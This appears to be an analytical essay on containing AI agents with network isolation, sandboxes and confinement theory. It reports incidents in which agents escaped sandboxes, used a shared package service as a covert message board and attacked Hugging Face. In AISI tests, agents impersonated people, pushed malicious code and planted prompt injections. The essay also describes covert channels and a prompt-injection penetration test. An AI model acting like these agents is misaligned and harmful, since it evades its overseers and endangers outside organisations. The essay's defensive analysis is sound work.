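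Singapore and Japan both began with broad separation from the internet and later reconnected office work, though Japan kept its most sensitive records separate. Their experience supports Hwang Suk-jin's proposal to set the level of separation in South Korean banks by the importance of each system. Office workers need the internet many times a day, so separation greatly disrupts their work. A register of identification numbers exchanges data with far fewer outside services, and officials can approve each service individually.

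### Who applied for South Korea's relief

Only 20 of the 49 eligible South Korean firms applied in the first round of exemptions for AI security tools, according to figures that the lawmaker Park Min-kyu gave parliament in October 2026. That is fewer than one would expect if isolation prevents banks from using the best defences. Do reports that Park blamed the exemption's non-renewable one-year term, which gives firms little time to recover the considerable cost of setting up a system.

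Firms may also have doubted their chances, since there were only ten places. Twice as many firms applied as could take part, so the low turnout doesn't show that banks saw little value in the tools. But for 29 firms, the benefits of a temporary connection apparently did not justify the expense and effort of applying, and a longer exemption might have changed their minds.

The trials give some evidence of what the isolated banks were missing. According to the regulator's interim review, reported in Financial News' *"Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026), the AI models examined several million to tens of millions of lines of source code within hours. They searched consistently for existing flaws, and the results did not depend on the user's experience. This could matter most to a small firm that has a few security staff but cannot hire a specialist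 in finding such flaws.

The review also concluded that the flaws were unlikely to lead to an incident straight away, because the firms had other protection, such as systems that detect and block intruders. A bank would still want to fix the flaws before an attacker got past those systems. The regulator has not yet published how many flaws the models found, how many were serious or how many reports were false alarms. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether the models improved the banks' security or mainly gave engineers a long list to check. The regulator plans to share the types of flaws and its advice with the whole industry, so firms that stayed isolated should get part of the benefit.

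### What restrictions cost an agent

Developers can measure how much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness more precisely than a ministry can, because they can give the agent the same task repeatedly under different rules. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with three attempts at each. In the open condition, the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. A middle condition removed only the administrator rights. The strictest condition also made most folders read-only and limited the agent to an allowlist of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the cloud version of Claude Code.

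The strictest condition lowered every agent's success rate, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost of a task by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Seven tasks became impossible, six because they required writing to protected folders and only one because it required a website that was missing from the allowlist.

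On the other 82 tasks, the attempts ended as follows.

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, and adding the allowlist and the read-only folders accounts for the other 1.8. On these tasks, a network allowlist therefore seems to have reduced success only slightly once the agent was working as an ordinary user. A complete block would probably reduce it more, since the allowlist's 205 domains include the main package registries.

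The agents seldom gave up. When the researchers ran two of the tasks 100 times in the open condition and 100 times in the strictest, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled under the strictest, nearly always because the agent was building a workaround. One task needed a statistics package, and in most attempts the agent found the usual download sites blocked. The agents tried alternatives until they found the package in a permitted software repository. That was a legitimate solution, but an agent that searches so persistently may also find an opening that the person who wrote the allowlist overlooked.

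### When the answer is online

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) directly compares agents with and without internet access on unsolved research problems. The model Qwen3.8-Max solved 5 of 82 problems offline and 5 with web access. It made substantial partial progress on 59 problems offline and 68 with web access. But replacing Claude Code with another agent program also raised that number to 68, with the model still offline.

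Results differ on tests based on problems that somebody has already solved, where a connected agent can look up the answer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects coding, examined 439 runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that in 312 of them the agent had looked up the published fix for the fault it was supposed to repair. Of the scored runs that did this, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. The researchers discarded all the results from connected agents and switched from a ban in the prompt to one enforced at the network level.

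The 25-point gap overstates how much a connection adds to the agent's ability. It does reflect a real benefit, since a working programmer who finds a published fix should usually use it. But the gap is a poor guide to new problems, which have no published fix.

Reviewing failed runs gives a better idea of how often an offline agent lacks something essential. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents update software documentation, examined 683 offline runs on tasks that no agent had completed acceptably. In 73 of them, the agent tried to use the network and failed. In 63 of those 73, it could have produced a correct answer without the network, because it was mostly trying to install or run tools to check its work. The other 10, or 1.5% of all the runs, needed outside information that the benchmark had not supplied. Writing documentation probably depends less on the internet than many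 tasks do, so an agent that compares mortgage rates, for instance, would lose far more.

How often an agent uses the web is a less useful measure of what it would lose in isolation. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents with internet access used the web in less than 1% of their tool calls, but a single call can download a package that the rest of the work depends on.

Researchers may also leave isolation incomplete so that agents can install packages. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to write specialised problem-solving programs without seeing the hidden test problems, which were available online. The researchers accepted that full network isolation would be more secure, but it would have stopped the agents from installing software. They instead turned off the web search tool and told the agents not to use the internet, so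 an agent that ignored the instruction could still have gone online.

Turning off one tool may not block the access it appears to control. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers disabled web search in Codex, but the agent could still search through separate connected apps. An audit of the logs found attempts to do so in 15 of 8,424 runs. The researchers excluded the five entire blocks of results that contained these attempts, and could not afford to repeat the experiment. The apps offered a way around the restriction, as the civil servant's phone did, but here the researchers had logs of what the agent did.

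### How a boundary can give an agent more freedom

A sandbox can also make an agent more useful. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function in forty files, running the program's tests after each change. If the agent needs permission for every command and the developer goes to lunch, it will stop at the first command and wait. In a sandbox that limits it to the project's folder and blocks the network, the agent can finish the job without asking for approval at each step, because the developer has already decided what it may reach.

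Anthropic reports that adding such a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. A developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would then see 8, and might read them more carefully. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, found that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to *An AI coding agent that can't run shell commands*. Both companies are describing their own products, and fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean more finished work. But sandboxing plausibly saves developers time, because they don't have to answer the prompts it makes unnecessary.

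The prompts also did some good. Claude Code's users refused about 7% of them, and a sandbox would not replace all of those refusals. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting files elsewhere on the computer, but the agent could still ruin the project it is working on, so the developer also needs a backup copy.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. They can also interfere with other defences. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran inside a virtual machine that isolated it from the rest of the computer, but this also prevented companies' security software from seeing what the agent was doing. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

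### When a connection is worth opening

To decide whether to open a connection, an owner can multiply the possible loss by how much the connection raises the yearly chance of that loss. If the result is less than the connection's yearly value, the owner should open it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company could save $2 million a year by letting a supplier monitor its machines over the internet, and that a serious attack would cost it $500 million. The connection is worth opening only if it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 0.4 percentage points (2/500), for example from 1% to less than 1.4%.

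The limit changes greatly with the size of the possible loss:

| Place | Yearly value of the connection | Possible loss | Largest acceptable rise in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | $2 million | $10 million | 20 percentage points |
| Company with a supplier link | $2 million | $500 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| Nuclear plant | $2 million | $100 billion | 0.002 percentage points |

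The office should almost certainly connect, even if its estimate of the risk is wrong by a factor of ten. The nuclear plant has to keep the added risk of an accident below 1 in 50,000 a year. No operator could confirm that from experience, because even if all of the world's 400 or so power reactors connected, a rise of that size would cause only about one extra accident in 125 years. The operator would need an engineering argument, such as the one for a diode.

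The plant's operators should also consider how much of the benefit a safer connection would provide. If a diode sending measurements out provided $1.8 million of the $2 million benefit at almost no risk, a two-way link would add only $200,000. The largest acceptable rise in risk would then be ten times smaller, at 1 in 500,000.

Experiments can measure how much a network connection adds to the value of an agent's work. If a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year, each worth $50, a connection that raises the success rate by two percentage points would bring in another $10,000 a year. For that gain, the company could accept an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points in the yearly probability of a $5 million loss. Any savings in running costs would add to the connection's value, and may be worth more than the extra successes.

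The calculation treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a small but certain loss. A company with $300 million in assets could not survive a $500 million loss, so it should demand a wider margin. The owner may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If a reactor's operator expected to pay only $10 billion of the $100 billion, it would accept ten times as much risk as its neighbours should want it to. The same applies to an AI developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computers.

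Some drawbacks of isolation are hard to express in money. *Proposal and Application of a Risk Assessment Method for Municipal Security Models*, which assesses Japan's three-part municipal networks, reports that the researchers' usual method covered only expense and risk reduction, when they also needed to weigh the burden on staff.

The added risk is the hardest number to estimate, because the risk of a sealed system can change too. A connection that brings faster updates or better monitoring might lower the chance of a serious attack, which would make it worth opening even if it earned nothing. Refusing a connection can also lead people to make their own. Suppose an official link would add 0.5 points of risk, above the company's limit of 0.4, but without it engineers would connect the machines through their phones, adding 0.3 points. Opening the official link then adds only 0.2 points compared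 with refusing it. The company might be safer refusing the link and confiscating the phones, but if it can't stop the phones, it should probably open the link and monitor it.

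## Do rules built to keep attackers out help to keep an agent in?

Isolation rules for banks and power stations are mostly designed for threats from outside, but an agent is already inside the network. It often holds credentials, and it may do harm because someone has misled it or because it pursues its task too far. A firewall that blocks outside connections to a turbine could also block an agent's connections to the outside, but only if someone has written rules for outbound traffic.

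### A program that cannot leak

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before there were AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a shop might rent a program that calculates its taxes. The shop can stop the program from opening other files, but the program has to see the shop's income and might pass the figures to the program's owner. Lampson calls a program confined if it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it. He accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, and asked only that they be unable to leak information.

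The tax program could leak the income figures in many ways. It could save them in a file that its owner can read, or keep them in memory until the owner next runs it. If the owner gets a copy of the shop's bill, the program could hide a figure in the last digits of the price. It could also signal a one by working the computer hard for a second and a zero by pausing for a second, while another program on the same machine measures its speed. Lampson called a route like this a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

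Any resource that a confined program shares with another program may become a channel. If one program can affect the resource and the other can detect the effect, they can communicate, and a suitable code makes their messages reliable however faint the effect is. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every such channel in even a moderately complex system. His strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He called it "quite impractical", since even opening a file requires a call to the operating system.

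He proposed a looser rule that lets a confined program call other programs, as long as the customer either trusts each one not to leak or confines it too. The customer has to trust the operating system, so its designers must find and block the channels it creates. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the file-like channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow the computer unreasonably.

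Lampson also mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how fast a covert channel can send data. The protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a program would need about 250,000 years to send a terabyte, which could hold the weights of a large AI model, but just over four minutes to send a 256-bit encryption key. A limit like this can therefore protect the weights, but protecting a key requires keeping it from the agent entirely.

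Lampson's rule about called programs closely fits the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but let them call a package service that was online. In Lampson's terms, it had trusted a program that it should have confined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately also used the service as shared storage to leave messages for one another.

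Covert channels matter less for some kinds of harm. A covert channel works only if an accomplice is monitoring it, and slowing down a computer does not let an agent break into a distant company's systems. The agents known to have attacked outsiders in 2026 used network connections and shared services, so developers should probably close those before addressing signals hidden in the machine's speed.

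### Three insiders on isolated networks

The closest human precedent for a misbehaving agent is someone with a security clearance who leaks documents. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all had access through their jobs to classified networks that the US government keeps separate from the internet, so none of them had to break in.

Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents in 2010 after copying many of them onto recordable discs. In March 2011, defence officials told the Senate that the department's reviews had found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had only a limited ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. By then it had stopped most computers on its secret-level network from writing to removable media. Some of the others still needed to do so for operations,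 and the department put them under strict controls, such as transfer stations that needed two people.

Snowden, a contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. The NSA responded with 40 security measures and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. The auditors examined seven that dealt with privileged access, the extra powers administrators need to run a system.

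Only two of the seven were fully effective. The NSA had sorted its administrators into tiers with different powers, and had counted them and removed privileged access from people who did not need it. Two more were partly in place. The agency had introduced two-person access to its data centres, but the auditors found unlocked racks of servers or other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. It had also begun requiring a second proof of identity, though not from every high-risk administrator. The other three had not worked. The NSA was not fully monitoring what privileged users did, and had not effectively reduced their number or reduced the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

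The auditors chose measures they thought carried a higher risk, so the other 33 may have gone better. Still, three years after a famous leak, an agency with strong reasons to fix the problem could not fully see what its administrators were doing.

Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had access to a top-secret network so he could maintain it. The FBI believes he began posting classified material in an online chat group in February 2022. He first typed out passages, and later took documents home and photographed them. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) reports that some staff thought a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they found on the network. The rules also required a "need to know", meaning that a person needed the particular information for their duties. An IT specialist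 could maintain the system without reading any intelligence, but the unit encouraged its specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered.

Supervision was weak too. At night, a crew of three might be the only people in the building, and one of them could work alone for hours. Nobody monitored what staff printed. Members of the unit knew of as many as four occasions when Teixeira had behaved suspiciously, and superiors ordered him more than once to stop looking at intelligence. But three people who knew they had to report this to security officials deliberately did not report all of it. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* says that the service has since reformed its procedures on need to know and access to classified material.

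### Which remedies suit an agent

Narrower access carries over best to agents. Teixeira needed to reach the machines but not the documents on them. An agent that updates a hospital's database software may need to restart the database without reading any patient's record. Developers can narrow access further than an employer can by giving each run its own credentials, which expire when the run ends. An airman would find it hard to work with new permissions for every task.

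Two-person approval is harder to apply to agents. It works for people partly because the second person judges independently and will share the blame if something goes wrong. A second copy of the same model faces no such consequences and may make the same mistake. In OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which would have counted as approval for the attack under a two-person rule that let agents approve each other's actions.

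A reviewing model might do better if it could see the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 only the tool results from the original's incident, they judged better than the original had. A human reviewer is even more independent but can approve only a small share of an agent's actions, so developers could reserve human approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing code or deleting records.

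An agent's activity is easier to record than an employee's. A sandbox can log every command and request, whereas nobody could log Teixeira reading a screen and remembering what he read. But a log helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. Teixeira's supervisors wrote memos about his behaviour, but security officials did not receive copies.

Some protections against human insiders have no good equivalent for agents. The threat of prison deters most employees but not an agent. Employers also run background checks, and the closest substitute for an agent is testing the model before release. Anthropic (2026) admits that its testing did not reveal misalignment as severe as the conduct in its incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Background checks have similar gaps. Teixeira's turned up some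 negative information, but he still got his clearance, and his unit never learned of the information.

### A rare event in 141,006 runs

Colleagues had time to notice Snowden, who took documents over about nine months, and Teixeira, who was arrested more than a year after his first posts. But OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters by 12 July.

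Agents also differ from employees in number. An agency might have one Snowden among thousands of administrators, but a developer can run the same agent 100,000 times, and each copy may search its surroundings for a way to finish its task. If one run in 100,000 finds and uses a gap in its sandbox, a tester who watched a few hundred runs would almost certainly not see it happen.

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs. If each of that many runs independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using a gap to break out, the chance of at least one breakout would be about 76% (1 − 0.99999^141,006). To cut that to 1%, the developer would need a rate of about 1 in 14 million per run. Nobody could confirm such a rate by watching, because 95% confidence would require about 42 million runs without a breakout.

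Real runs are not independent, partly because many of them share a sandbox or a supplier. Suppose there are 141 sandboxes with 1,000 runs in each, one sandbox in 100 has a gap, and one run in 1,000 uses a gap if its sandbox has one. The average rate is still one in 100,000, but the chance of at least one breakout falls to about 59%. The expected number of breakouts stays at 1.4, so they tend to come in groups. For example, all seven of the Anthropic runs that broke into real systems took place in one supplier's environments, and four of them attacked the same company. Grouping also helps developers, because closing the gap in one sandbox protects all 1,000 of its runs.

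Runs may also share a model and a set of tasks. If one copy of a model tends to keep going when it should stop, the other copies probably will too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test they were taking, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A test with many impossible tasks should therefore produce more breakouts than average.

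Agents can also learn from one another's discoveries. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once one agent posts instructions for using a gap, the next agent's chance of using it could be closer to one in two than one in 100,000.

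This makes a quick and complete response to the first breakout very important. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the package service in early July, after heavy use by the agents caused an outage. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the people leading the response did not know what the board had been for. By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

### When reading is as dangerous as sending

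Prompt injection changes what a one-way link can do. Suppose an insurance company's agent reads claims emailed by customers and updates their files. One email contains a hidden instruction to approve a false claim and send the attacker a list of policyholders.

If a diode lets emails in and nothing out, the list stays inside, but the agent can still approve the false claim. If the company reverses the diode, no email can reach the agent, so the attacker can't instruct it that way. But the agent then has no claims to process, and it can send out anything it can read. A one-way link can protect either the company's secrets or the integrity of its records (their freedom from improper changes), but not both. An agent that answers customers also needs traffic in both directions.

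Computer scientists ran into this conflict in the 1970s, when they wrote formal rules for systems with several levels of access. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrets by letting a program read only from its own level and below, and write only to its own level and above, so secret information never flows down. The Biba model protects integrity by reversing both rules, so unreliable information never flows up. A system that applies both models to the same set of levels lets no information pass between them, which is the same result as Lampson's impractical rule.

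In practice, attacks on agents often use both inbound and outbound connections. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how security testers at IBM attacked two commercial agents in 2025. One of the agents helped programmers fix problems reported on GitHub. Anyone able to file a report could include instructions that the web page did not display. A programmer saw a harmless report and asked the agent to deal with it, and the agent read the hidden text as well. The testers used such instructions to make the agent connect to a computer they controlled, and from there they reached stored copies of other customers' code.

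The agent's developers had treated the programmer's request as consent to whatever the agent did next. They had assumed that their cloud systems were secure enough because other applications already ran there safely. Eykholt and colleagues reply that those applications do a fixed set of things, whereas an agent writes and runs new code in response to what it reads. For that reason, they call the agent a "controllable insider threat". Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the testers from taking remote control, but the hidden text could still have changed the fix that the agent recommended.

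The underlying weakness is that a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agent programs and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted material into the same context, the text that the model works from, whereas an operating system would keep two programs' memory separate. The agents also enforced limits on file access at the same level of privilege as the part that processes incoming text, so an attacker who subverts that part may be able to remove the limits.

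Lampson's treatment of the bill suggests a partial remedy. If the form of the bill is restricted enough, a program can hide only a few bits in it. The insurance company could apply the same idea to inbound emails. One agent, with no access to files or tools, would read each email and pass on only a claim number and one of five categories. A second agent, which never sees the email, would do the work. A hidden instruction could make the first agent choose the wrong category, but an instruction to send a list of policyholders could not reach the second agent. The company would lose any information in the email that did not fit this format, so the method suits routine claims better than unusual ones.

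### Deliberate access in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the abilities of advanced models, ran a test in which agents did not need to find a gap in the isolation, because the testers had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

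In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It planted prompt injections where it thought other AI systems might read them.

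The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the last day, AISI's general security monitoring noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a fitting term for an agent that pursues a wish in a way nobody wanted.

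The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems throughout, and no agent tried to break out of it. A check that the isolation matched the plan would have found nothing wrong, because the plan included internet access. The failure was closer to the one in Teixeira's unit, because the testers gave the agents access to download tools and nothing limited them to that use. The prompts did not forbid them to use the internet in other ways or to deceive people, since AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told.

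Some of the prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This probably increased the misbehavior but cannot fully explain it, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included at least one such action. That is far more than one in 100,000, and a developer should not assume that a rate measured in sealed tests will hold once an agent is online. The nine runs were also not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

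An ordinary allowlist would probably have stopped the traffic through Tor and the file-transfer service, but not the malicious code, because coding agents' allowlists commonly include GitHub. Blocking posts to GitHub, or copying the tools into the sandbox beforehand, would have been more effective.

### What official guidance asks for

AISI responded by tightening access, and recommends that other evaluators do the same. Its staff must now justify allowing internet access in a hacking test. It is also building detailed network controls for these tests, like those it already used in all its other tests, and monitors that can block an action during a run. It says containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its task and to limit in advance how far it could go.

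In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, which includes the control systems of industrial plants. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions and want people to remain responsible for them. When an AI system outside the plant needs data, they prefer designs that push the data out to it over designs that give it lasting access to the plant's systems.

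An outward-pointing diode fits this advice well. The AI system might study a pump's vibration readings and warn that a bearing is wearing out, and an engineer would decide whether to stop the pump. A prompt injection could produce a false warning but could not operate the pump. The readings could leak, but most plants would mind that much less than an attacker operating the pump. The arrangement works because the plant needs only advice from the AI system, so it would not suit an agent whose job was to run the pump.

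In the same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. It therefore wants them to limit the damage with ordinary safeguards outside the model. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers should not have access to powerful tools while it does so. This is a form of isolation, but it separates untrusted input from powerful tools rather than one network from another.

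AISI recommends that ordinary organisations take basic security measures and check code from outsiders more carefully, and notes that such good practice helped prevent the worst outcomes in its own incident. It does not tell these organisations to isolate themselves from agents.

### A barrier that ignores motives

Supporters of isolation can reply that they don't need to know why an agent misbehaves. Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its own incidents within six weeks, and AISI's evidence about what its agents believed is still mixed. A closed connection would have protected the outside companies whatever the explanation. It would also protect them from an agent that was following a stranger's hidden instructions, or one whose user had told it to attack.

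This is a strong argument, because an agent's motives are hard to establish even afterwards, with a full record of what it wrote and did. A developer who relies on judging those motives has to do so while the agent is working, with less evidence. Rules built against outsiders help contain an agent to the extent that they close connections, but much less where they rely on trusting whoever has logged in.

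But the reply depends on the barrier holding, and OpenAI's agents got through theirs. It also covers only the harm an agent does through its connections. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure one of several necessary layers and says a model should still behave well when the other layers fail.

Even a perfect sandbox has to let the agent's work out, or there would be no reason to run the agent. Suppose an agent with no network access writes a billing program, and a developer copies it to the company's live servers. If the program contains a hidden flaw, the developer has carried it across the boundary, much as contractors probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Lampson would have classed the finished program with the bill, as a legitimate channel that the customer cannot simply close. The company can have someone else review the code, and can first run it in a second sandbox with made-up customer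 data. During the British incident, a member of the public took a similar precaution by opening the agent's suspicious code in an isolated environment built for that purpose.
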